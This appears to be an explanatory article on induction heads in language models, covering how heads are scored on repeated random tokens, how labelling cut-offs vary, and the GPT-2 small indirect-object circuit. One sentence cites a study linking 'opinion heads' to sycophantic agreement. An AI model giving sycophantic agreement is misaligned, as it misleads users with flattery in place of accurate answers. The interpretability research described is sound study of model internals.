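# Attention heads that score as induction heads but also do other work

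## What an induction head is and how heads are given that label

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token at every step. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that came after it last time and raises the probability that the same token comes next. If a novel has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction after the next "Mrs". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found such heads in very small models. They named them by analogy with inductive reasoning, in which B will probably follow A again because it did before.

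Researchers usually assign the label with a short test. They give the model a string of random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measure where each head attends. Random tokens carry no grammar or meaning, so repetition is almost the only useful cue. Ordinary text has many more cues, and some heads that do well on the test do other work there, such as helping to detect that a name has occurred twice or helping to suppress a copy.

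Heads that score well on the induction test may also do other work, which complicates causal claims about them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. But if a researcher deletes every head that scores well on the test, in a model of any size, and some ability collapses, this shows only that the ability depended on those heads. It may not have depended on induction, because deleting a head removes everything the head does. The claim that "induction heads cause this" could therefore mean that induction produces the ability, or that the same heads produce it by doing something else.

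### What a head reads and what it writes

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and every component reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability for that token.

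In a transformer, MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) process each position separately, while attention heads move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. "Head 5.5" means layer 5, head 5, counting from zero. Head 5.5 of GPT-2 small has no particular relation to head 5.5 of any other model.

Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. A head has four matrices of learned weights, and it uses three of them to compute a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i at every position. The attention from position i to an earlier position j (or to i itself) is

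A(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m), summing over all m ≤ i.

Implementations also divide the dot products by a constant, which makes no difference to the argument. The weights for each position i are positive and sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the values and multiplies it by its fourth matrix:

output at i = W_O Σ A(i, j) v_j, summing over all j ≤ i.

W_Q and W_K affect the head's output only through their product, and so do W_O and W_V. Elhage and colleagues therefore split the head into a QK (query-key) circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an OV (output-value) circuit, which determines what it writes as a result. Because the two circuits are separable, heads that attend to the same tokens can write different things. For example, one head may raise the logit of the token it attends to while another lowers it, so a label based only on attention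 does not establish what the head writes.

Heads in later layers also read what earlier heads have written, and they can use it in their queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Induction depends on composition through the keys, called K-composition.

### A mechanism from 2021 and a behavioural test from 2022

The original induction heads were found in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose the text contains the tokens A B … A. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from B to A and writes information about A into the residual stream at B. In the second layer, the induction head uses that information to compute its key at B. Its query at the second A also describes A, so the query matches the key and the head attends to B. Its OV circuit then copies B into the prediction for the next token. If A has not occurred before, the head attends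 to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing to the prediction.

A model needs at least two layers to form an induction head. Without an earlier head's output to read, an attention score depends only on the two tokens it connects, but an induction head has to match one of those tokens with a neighbour of the other.

Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the weights. If nearly all of a matrix's eigenvalues are positive, the matrix tends to map a token onto itself, which means matching in a QK circuit and copying in an OV circuit. All the induction heads in their model scored near the positive extreme for both circuits. They call mostly positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

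Even in toy models, the two-head account is incomplete. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind one diagram, and the corrected version showed two induction heads also drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured the gap in a replication note printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In a model small enough for researchers to read the weights directly, he replaced an induction head's attention with an idealised rule that attends to exact matches of the form A B … A and otherwise to the first token. The rule recovered about 65% of the loss in prediction quality that comes from removing the head. Allowing for longer matches, where A B C … A B leads to C, recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter or so of the head's contribution came from attention that neither rule describes.

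Larger models have MLPs, and those make such readings much harder. So in 2022 Olsson and colleagues changed the definition. On their account an induction head is any head that shows two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- prefix matching: the head attends to "the token which induction would suggest comes next";
- copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

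The test uses repeated random tokens because, on natural text, a head that merely copies plausible-looking words could pass for an induction head. With random tokens, no word is more plausible than another, so a head can succeed only by using the repetition.

The 2021 definition requires a particular circuit, while the 2022 definition requires only the behaviour that this circuit produces. A head could produce that behaviour in another way, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2. There, an earlier head detects duplicates by attending from a token to its previous copy, and it passes that copy's position to the induction head's query. The induction head shifts the position forward by one and attends there. This route does not use a previous-token head.

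Many writers conflate the two definitions. *Some common confusion about induction heads* argues that a typical account introduces induction heads through the two-layer circuit, then cites evidence about their importance in large models, where researchers picked out the heads by behaviour alone. This criticism seems right, so when a paper on a large model reports "induction heads", the safe assumption is that it has measured a behaviour on random tokens and that nobody has traced the circuit.

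### Three scores, worked by hand

Take N random tokens followed by their copy, so that positions N+1 to 2N repeat positions 1 to N. The token at position N+i first occurred at position i, and the token after that first occurrence is at position i+1. The induction score, which many papers call the prefix-matching score, is the average attention between those places:

induction score = (1/N) Σ A(N+i, i+1), for i from 1 to N.

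When i equals N the target is position N+1, the first token of the copy, which did indeed follow. The duplicate-token score comes from the same run of the model, with the target one place earlier:

duplicate-token score = (1/N) Σ A(N+i, i), for i from 1 to N.

The duplicate-token score picks out heads that attend from a token to its own earlier occurrence. Induction heads attend to the token right after that occurrence, and published descriptions have confused the two positions. Olsson and colleagues corrected their wording of prefix matching six months after publication. The essay on common confusions describes the prefix-matching score as attention to the first occurrence of the repeated token, which is where duplicate-token heads attend.

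In their own measurements Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens, leave out the most and least common ones, repeat the string four times and average over ten examples. For copying they use 25 random tokens without any repetition. They take what the head writes, convert it directly into logits, subtract the mean and set every negative value to zero. Then they compare the rise for the attended token with the rise for all tokens in the sample, and rescale the ratio to run from −1 to 1. A simplified form is enough for hand calculation. If r is the attended tokens' share of the total rise, then

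copying score = 2r − 1.

In this example, the string is "fox lamp seven rope", followed by its copy, so N is 4. The numbers below are invented. For convenience, all three scores use the same eight tokens. The "attended token" is the one that gets most of the attention.

| Position and token | Attention to the same token earlier | Attention to the token after it | Attention elsewhere | Rise in attended token's logit | Rise in other logits |
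|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, fox | 0.10 | 0.70 (lamp) | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 6, lamp | 0.20 | 0.60 (seven) | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 7, seven | 0.05 | 0.80 (rope) | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 8, rope | 0.25 | 0.50 (fox) | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The induction score is (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.65. The duplicate-token score is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.15. The attended tokens gain 6.0 in total and the other tokens gain 2.0, so r = 6.0 / 8.0 = 0.75 and the copying score is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. Most researchers would call this an induction head.

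The definition of an induction head sets no minimum score, so applying the label takes judgment. Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum on which some heads score well above chance. A list of "the induction heads" in a model therefore depends on the cutoff someone chose. "Induction-scoring head" is a more careful term for a head with a high induction score, since it makes no claim about what else the head does.

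A head's attention from any position sums to 1, so its induction and duplicate-token scores cannot add up to more than 1, and it cannot score near the maximum on both. The same head could still attend to the token after the duplicate on random strings and to the duplicate itself in an English sentence. Neither score would show this difference, because both are measured only on random strings.

Copying scores follow only the direct path from the head to the logits, so they miss effects that pass through later layers. One head that Olsson and colleagues present as a translation head scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, and they suspect later processing is the reason. Because negative values are set to zero, a score of −1 shows that the head raises only other tokens, but not how far the attended token's logit falls. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues,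 2022) uses the similar term "copy score" for the proportion of names that a head's OV circuit places among its top five predictions when given that name as input. Copy scores and copying scores are therefore not comparable.

The test is still useful for finding heads that use context, but a head's behavior on random tokens may not show what it does on other text. *Some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that some heads do complicated work on natural text and perform induction only when a random string contains nothing more useful. This is a conjecture, but it fits the translation example. The test may also miss heads that matter. In a comment under the essay, its author reports that some heads in GPT-2 small had low induction scores, yet replacing the distant context in their input with unrelated text strongly affected the model's predictions. It remained unclear what those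 heads were doing.

### Tools for finding out what a head does

To learn what a head contributes to a task, researchers need a measure of success and some way of interfering with the head.

The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the main wrong one. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", so the logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. Logit differences are log odds, so 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

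Ablation means replacing a component's output and measuring what gets worse. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation instead uses the average output over a set of reference texts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice.

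Olsson and colleagues mainly report a variant of ablation that preserves attention patterns. They run the model once and record where every head attends, then run it again with one head's output set to zero and all the other heads fixed to their recorded patterns. This gives a cleaner measure of what the head adds to the output, but it leaves in place any influence the head had on where later heads attend. A head that works mainly by redirecting later attention can therefore appear to contribute little.

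Path patching is narrower than ablation. Wang and colleagues replace what one head sends to one target, such as the queries of a particular later head, with what that head produces on a different input. Routes through other heads keep their original values, and everything after the target runs as normal. If the logit difference drops, the connection carried information the task needs.

Researchers can study a model without interfering with it by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. They interpret a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active, and many features have a recognisable meaning. If one head's output contributes to unrelated features, that is some evidence that the head does several jobs, although the sum only approximates the activations and different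 training runs can yield different features.

A head is polysemantic if it performs two or more unrelated functions in different contexts, so the label depends on which functions count as unrelated. Olsson and colleagues argue that heads which copy random strings can take on "a more expanded role" in large models, where they match tokens that are similar in meaning but not necessarily identical. On that view, a head that both translates and repeats text literally has a single broad function, because copying English is the same as translating English into English. The IOI task raises a different difficulty. In that task, the induction heads attend where the textbook account predicts, but later heads use their output as a pointer to the position of the repeated name. Whether that is a second function depends on whether "function" means what the head computes or how the rest of the model uses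 the result.

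## What the repeated-random-token test picks out

### Results on GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues first named the heads in GPT-2 small that take part in the IOI task, based on how those heads behave on IOI sentences. They then used the repeated-random-token test to check the names. They drew 100 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, followed them with an exact copy, and measured where each of the 144 heads attended.

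Two of the heads Wang and colleagues had named induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, had induction scores among the five highest in the model. To test copying, they measured how far each head's output raised the logit of the token that came next in the repeated string. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the twenty that contributed most, which is a looser standard than the one for attention because twenty is about one head in seven. The results also fit the names of other heads. Heads 4.11 and 2.2, which attend to the previous token in IOI sentences, had the two highest previous-token scores on random strings. The duplicate token heads 3.0 and 0.1 had two of the three highest duplicate-token scores.

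Name movers attend to a name near the end of an IOI sentence and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues did not class them as induction heads, but noticed that most of them also write toward the next token on repeated random strings, while the negative heads write against it. In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the paper with Wang, used the same charts to place name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in the top 10% of heads (about fourteen) on both attention and copying, alongside 5.5 and 6.9. All four therefore count as induction heads by the behavioural definition.

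In the IOI circuit, heads 5.5 and 6.9 help to mark a name as repeated, and heads 9.6 and 9.9 write the answer several layers later. The test cannot distinguish the two pairs, because it records only where a head attends and which logits its output raises directly. Deleting every head in GPT-2 small that passes at the 10% level would therefore remove two of the three main name movers along with the heads that detect repetition.

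The test can also miss a head that responds only to certain words. Wang and colleagues found that head 0.10 attends, somewhat diffusely, from the second mention of a name in an IOI sentence to the first, but it does not stand out on the duplicate-token score. On web text, they saw that it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence. A string of random tokens contains few names. The induction score could similarly miss a head that performed induction only on names, or only on code or dates.

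### Whether heads with other jobs fall back on induction

Variengien conjectures that heads that do complicated work on natural text "fall back" on induction when given a random string, which would explain why such different heads pass the test. He compares the test to judging a neuron by its activity on a narrow set of inputs, when the neuron might also respond to inputs outside that set.

To confirm the conjecture, researchers would have to identify heads by their richer job, without looking at induction scores, and then check whether those heads score higher than others on random strings. A better test would be to remove the cues from a text in stages and see whether a head's attention moves from its usual target to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

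The name movers fit the claim, since Wang and colleagues found them through IOI and saw their behaviour on random strings afterwards. But that is two heads in one small model. Olsson and colleagues supply examples from a much larger one, with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They present three heads that pass the test on random tokens and also examine them on other text:

| Head | Induction score | Copying score | Behaviour on other text |
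|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 | Repeats names, phrases and whole sentences from a novel |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 | Attends to the matching word in an earlier language |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 | Attends to an earlier line of the same kind |

Olsson and colleagues examined the translation head using one sentence in English, then French, then German. The head attends to the earlier word whose meaning should come next. Because word order differs between the languages, its attention jumps back and forth, whereas the attention of a head that copied literally would advance one token at a time. The head does not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, but its direct contributions favour the correct translation overall.

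The pattern-matching head had a harder task. Each line of an artificial list pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a colon and a digit that depends on the combination: a month with an animal gets 0, a month with a fruit 1, a colour with an animal 2, and a colour with a fruit 3. To predict the digit from earlier examples, the head has to find a line that matches both categories. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons went to correct positions, compared with the roughly 25% expected if it attended equally to the four kinds of line. It could often ignore a misleading word. For example, on "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird".

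These examples show that one head can pass the test and also do something more abstract. They do not show how often this happens, because Olsson and colleagues chose heads that illustrate the point. Olsson and colleagues also ran no ablations on their large models, and they rate this line of evidence as establishing only "plausibility". The examples also do not show that the heads fall back on literal copying. Such a head may have a single broad function that includes literal copying. Olsson and colleagues also suggest that it may copy literally when it acts alone and more abstractly when it uses the output of earlier layers. All of these explanations predict high scores on random tokens.

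Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, come closer to the test that the fallback claim needs. They looked for heads that copy whole words, using words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing). Their prompt contained random tokens followed by a word, then the same random tokens again. They took a head's output at the last random token, just before the word would repeat, and inserted it into a run whose first half held unrelated tokens. They then measured how much the probability of the word's second token rose. A head that raises this probability from that position is probably carrying information about the whole word. To find literal copiers, they repeated the procedure with random tokens in place of the word and measured the probability of the first of these replacement tokens.

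In all four models studied, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best word copiers and the best literal copiers overlapped little, and the two scores did not correlate. The literal copiers are close to what the standard test finds. In Llama-2-7b, their score correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next random token. Removing the word copiers from Llama-2-7b damaged its performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When the literal copiers were removed instead, it failed to copy nonsense but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. Without its top 32 literal copiers, Llama-3-8b could no longer reproduce a Python loop exactly and wrote an equivalent list comprehension instead. The results for literal copiers in Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

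Most word copiers did not do well on random tokens, which suggests that heads with richer jobs do not generally fall back on induction. One exception, head 11.2 of Llama-2-7b, ranked third among the literal copiers and also attended to the ends of words. Another, head 13.23, was a word copier that gave up to 0.20 of its attention to the next random token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top word copiers had scored highly on literal copying earlier in training, so they may have begun as ordinary induction heads and then lost the behaviour that the test measures.

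Variengien himself reports that some heads in GPT-2 small depend on distant context despite low induction scores, which also counts against a general version of the claim. Those heads use context but do not fall back on induction, a possibility his essay allows for. The result shows that the induction score does not measure how much a head depends on context, but it has no bearing on whether high-scoring heads also do other work. Some of the low-scoring heads may perform a kind of induction that random tokens never trigger, much as head 0.10 detects repeated names.

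The term "fallback" therefore seems to fit some heads but not heads in general. A high score doesn't show what else a head does, and a head that does more complex work may not score highly.

### A score computed on ordinary text

One remedy is to compute the score on ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) does this for Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's models. HeadVis is a tool for inspecting attention heads. Its induction score averages attention over the same kind of position pairs as the random-token score, wherever they occur in a standard dataset.

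Testing heads on ordinary text measures them on the kind of text that models normally process, but without the control that random tokens provide, because a head may attend to a plausible word for reasons other than repetition. A high score on ordinary text is therefore better evidence than a high score on random tokens that a head attends to the right place in practice, but weaker evidence that it does so because of repetition.

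Both scores count only exact matches between tokens. Luger and colleagues write that theirs "does not track fuzzy induction", in which the earlier context is similar but not identical to the current one. They found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely, for example across languages, between antonyms, or between "aunt" and "uncle".

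Luger and colleagues describe a head that matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". They broke its attention down into features and found that a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacts with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head is looser than literal induction only in how it chooses where to attend. Its output works the same way as in literal induction, because it attends to a line break and promotes a line break.

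"Gleam" had not appeared before in the text, so the average excludes this position. Where a word does recur, any attention the head gives to a rhyme can only lower its score. Such a head might score higher on random strings, which have few rhyming lines for it to attend to. Computing both scores for the same heads would show how much this matters. Using ordinary text answers the objection that random strings are unlike anything the model was built for, but a head that matches on sound or meaning can still look like a weak induction head.

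### Differences between one induction head and another

Even heads that match literal repetition do not all work the same way. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. To pick them, they compared every head's attention with that of head 15.4, which shows the characteristic pattern, and found a cluster of similar heads in the same layer.

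Saanum and Schulz gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. Head 15.1 attended mostly to the latest repetition and head 15.6 to the first, while head 15.4 spread its attention about equally over all of them. Head 15.7 also attended to all the repetitions, but it attended to the tokens around the expected one as well. When they scrambled the word order of the third repetition, so that it no longer predicted what came next, heads 15.4 and 15.7 almost stopped attending to it.

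In a further experiment, Saanum and Schulz made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each three times in mixed order. Every word had several possible successors, depending on the version. Most heads attended more to the successor from the matching version. Head 15.7 attended evenly at first and began to attend more to the matching version only after the third phrase. They suggest an adaptive mechanism, perhaps one that uses prediction errors. A simpler possibility is that these heads match on several preceding tokens, as Redwood's researchers saw in a small model. That would explain the greater attention to the matching version, but not obviously head 15.7's delay.

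The usual form of the test would hide most of these differences. If a random string appears only twice, each token in the copy has at most one earlier occurrence, so a head that prefers the first occurrence gets the same score as one that prefers the last. In ordinary text, tokens often have several earlier occurrences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the examples of "the" and "New", which can be followed by many different tokens within a single document. Saanum and Schulz report attention patterns for a few heads in one model, so it is still unknown how much the differences affect the model's predictions.

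### How the cut-off changes the class

In GPT-2 small, selecting the five highest induction scores can include only three heads besides 5.5 and 6.9, while selecting the top 10% on both scores includes name movers 9.6 and 9.9. The choice of rule probably matters more in larger models, because Olsson and colleagues found that the distribution of scores was less sharp there than in small ones.

Some studies fix the number of heads in advance. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), which studies systems that pass speech to a language model, ranks heads by induction score on 50 repeated random tokens and labels the top k as induction heads. Fixing k makes it easy to compare these heads with k random heads from the same layers, as the paper does. But a top-k rule always returns k heads, even if only a few of them perform much induction.

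Requiring a high copying score as well can shrink the class greatly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scores the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and requires the 95th percentile on both measures. About 51 heads pass each threshold, but only 7 pass both. About 3 would pass both by chance if the scores were unrelated. The paper uses the comparison to argue that its "opinion heads", which it links to sycophancy, are not induction heads. That conclusion depends partly on the rule, since a class of 51 heads is more likely to include some opinion heads than a class of 7.

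Researchers disagree about whether to include the copying score. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found the copying and attention scores so highly correlated that it reports mainly the attention score. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that attention alone is the better marker. It cites earlier work that removed heads from a model one at a time, starting with those with the lowest copying scores, and found that the total capacity for copying fell almost linearly from the start. If nearly every head copies a little, copying does not distinguish induction heads from the rest.

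A head can attend to the right token without promoting it. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models with high induction scores and negative copying scores, and a rule based on attention alone would count these as induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tests the difference more directly, using a method that traces a component back to the training examples that gave rise to it. A version that used only where the head attends was worse at finding the examples that promote induction than a version that also used the head's output. Even when two measures correlate well across all the heads in a model, most of which do no induction, they can disagree about which heads rank highest.

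A low cut-off, by contrast, risks including heads that have not learned induction. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trained a model with HAPAX, a method that does not optimise for copying from context, and induction scores fell but did not vanish. The paper then inserted the layer 4 output of a partly trained model into a model with random weights. Up to that layer, the partly trained model had previous-token heads but no strong induction heads. The highest induction score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded were among the top five by the end of ordinary training. Some heads therefore seem to lean toward the induction pattern before any training, once they receive information about previous tokens, so a score of about 0.1 is poor evidence that a head has learned induction.

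## Circuit tracing: induction heads that detect duplicate names

To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small has to detect that John occurs twice and then choose the other name. Heads 5.5 and 6.9, which both pass the repeated-random-token test, take part in this. Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the two heads point later heads to the place where John first appeared, rather than writing the answer themselves. They studied one small model and sentences built from 15 templates. Later studies have looked for the same arrangement in other sentences, tasks and models, with mixed results.

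### From the repeated name to the answer

Five positions in the sentence matter. IO is the indirect object, "Mary". S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject, "John", and S1+1 is the word after the first mention, "went". END is the final "to", where the model predicts the next word.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards, using path patching to find the heads that most affect the logits at END, then the heads that feed those heads, and so on. They took the replacement values from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. The circuit is easier to follow in the order information moves through the model.

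Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend from "went" to the "John" just before it and write information about that name at "went". Two kinds of head locate the first "John" from the second. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend directly to it, while induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", where the previous-token heads wrote information about "John". Both kinds write into the residual stream at the second "John".

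Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) then bring this information to END. On average they give 0.51 of their attention to the second "John", and their output changes the queries of the name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. This change makes the name movers attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary", which gets 0.59 of their attention on average. They then copy "Mary" to the output. Their copy scores are above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

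When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit still produced a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the whole model's 3.56. They then removed groups of heads from the circuit as well:

| Group | Heads | Attention | Logit difference without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 to S1 | 1.31 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, and the less precise 0.10 | S2 to S1 | 0.60 |
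| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, and the less precise 5.8 and 5.9 | S2 to S1+1 | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END to S2 | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END to IO | 2.11 |

The circuit has 26 heads. The ten missing from the table are two negative heads, which lower the logits of the names they attend to, and eight backup name movers. The backups make the name movers look less important than the heads that feed them. In the whole model, removing all three main name movers cut the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads copied the name in their place.

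### What the induction heads pass on

At the second "John" (S2), a textbook induction head would raise the logit of "went", because "went" followed the first "John". The sentence actually continues with "gave", and predicting the word after S2 doesn't help predict the word after END, four tokens later. The heads with large direct effects on the answer are all in layers 9 to 11, so any contribution from heads 5.5 and 6.9 has to travel through other heads. Path patching showed that it travels mainly through the values of the S-inhibition heads, which means the induction heads affect what the S-inhibition heads carry from S2 to END more than where those heads attend.

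Wang and colleagues distinguished two signals that the S-inhibition heads could carry. A token signal identifies the repeated name, so the name movers avoid "John" wherever it appears, while a position signal identifies the position of S1, so they avoid whatever name is there. In an ordinary IOI sentence, both signals lead the name movers to avoid the same name. To separate the two effects, the researchers recorded the S-inhibition heads' outputs on an altered sentence and inserted them into a run on the original. The sentences below illustrate the six combinations for the example about Mary and John.

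| Sentence that supplies the S-inhibition output | Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John … John gave | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| When Anna and Peter … Peter gave | original | unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| When John and Mary … Mary gave | original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| When John and Mary … John gave | inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
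| When Peter and Anna … Peter gave | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| When Mary and John … Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

In the fourth row, the inserted output still identifies John as the repeated name but points to the first of the two name slots, where "Mary" stands in the original sentence. The logit difference drops below zero, meaning the model now prefers "John", so the position signal has a stronger effect than the name signal when the two conflict.

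The fitted values come from a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token.

Position is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one. Token is 1 for the original, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted one. Wang and colleagues report a mean error of 7% of the baseline. All six measured values exceed the fitted ones by 0.14 to 0.45, so the model may also have a slight preference for the right name that depends on neither signal.

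They then patched the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads. Outputs from sentences with an altered position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop they had obtained by patching the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place reduced it by less than 8% of that drop. These heads therefore supply nearly all of the position signal and very little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads could get the token signal directly from S2, since the token there is "John".

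Wang and colleagues patched both kinds of head at the same time, so the 88% applies to them together. It shows that the position signal passes through this group, but not how much of it comes from the induction heads alone.

It is also uncertain what "position" means here. When the experimenters lengthened the beginning of the sentences but kept S1 and S2 the same distance apart, the logit difference barely changed (from 3.56 to 3.57), so the signal does not depend on the absolute position of S1. They expect it to encode the distance between the two mentions. But swapping the two names in the first clause also changes the word after S1, which is "went" in "When Mary and John went" and "and" in "When John and Mary went". That word alone would be enough to identify which name slot S1 occupied, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the signal in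 roughly this way, as a duplicate before or after "and". If so, heads 5.5 and 6.9 may be moving information about the next token after all, but to S2, where later heads read it, rather than to the output.

Wang and colleagues say they did not investigate how the induction heads produce the signal. More is known about where these heads attend. Path patching showed that heads 2.2 and 4.11 act on the induction heads' keys at S1+1, as the two-layer account of induction requires. No head had a significant effect through the induction heads' queries, although Olsson and colleagues had described such a route in GPT-2. On the output side, Wang and colleagues did not analyse the weights of heads 5.5 and 6.9 as Elhage and colleagues did for their toy model, or check that the duplicate token heads' OV circuits copy positional information. They also left the MLPs largely unexamined. Removing every MLP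 after the first layer took the logit difference to −1.1, so MLPs may supply some of the missing steps.

### Duplicate token heads and fuzzy induction heads

The duplicate token heads seem to give the circuit a second way to get the same information. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to S1 itself, so they do not depend on a previous-token head.

Heads 5.8 and 5.9 are harder to classify, and Wang and colleagues call them fuzzy induction heads. From S2, head 5.8 attends more to S1+1 than to any other token except the first one in the text, but the weight is below 0.1. Head 5.9 attends to S1+1 and to tokens before S1. Both heads mainly affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads at S2, which influence how much END attends to S2. Head 0.10, the fuzzy duplicate token head, also acts through these keys. Wang and colleagues suggest that these three heads amplify a position signal written by the clearer heads.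 Heads 0.1 and 3.0 affect the keys in the opposite direction, which slightly hurts performance.

An amplifier of this kind would explain why the losses in the knockout results add up to more than the circuit's 3.1 logits. Removing the four induction heads lowers the total by about 2.1, and removing the three duplicate token heads lowers it by about 2.5. If the two groups simply added their contributions, a circuit without either would strongly favour John, despite having almost no information about which name had occurred twice. The groups must therefore depend on each other in some way. An S-inhibition head carries to END the product of its attention to S2 and the information it finds there, so weakening the attention makes the information less useful. This explanation is a guess from the arithmetic, and no experiment has tested it.

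The four induction heads differ in importance. With only head 5.5 left of the four, the circuit's logit difference is 2.12, and with only 6.9 it is 1.46. To show an effect for the fuzzy heads, Wang and colleagues first removed both negative heads, which raised the logit difference to 4.07. Removing 5.9 as well lowered it to 3.33, while removing 5.8 lowered it to 3.83. They chose these comparisons to show that each head matters in at least one setting, so the figures are not typical effects.

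The drop to 0.97 is large, cutting the odds in favour of the right name from about 22 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. But it was measured in a stripped-down circuit where all other heads are fixed at their average output and cannot compensate. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model very differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09. All four sets they list include head 5.5 or head 5.8, so the published account does not fully capture what happens in the full model when this part of the circuit is damaged.

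*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses a different method, which estimates how relevant each head is to the S-inhibition heads at S2. It found 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 3.0, as Wang and colleagues did, but found 5.10 instead of 6.9. Head 5.5 has the best support of the group because it passes the random-token test, both methods find it, and knocking it out has a larger effect than knocking out the other clear induction head.

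### Sentences in which both names are repeated

Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as a three-step procedure: list the names, drop any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. If both names occur twice, the procedure has no name left to output. They tested this case by adding a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the subject in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the model preferred the subject in only 0.4% of cases, so the added text alone did not cause the errors.

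The second "Mary" interfered, as expected from the circuit, but the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one more than three-quarters of the time. The three-step procedure cannot explain this result.

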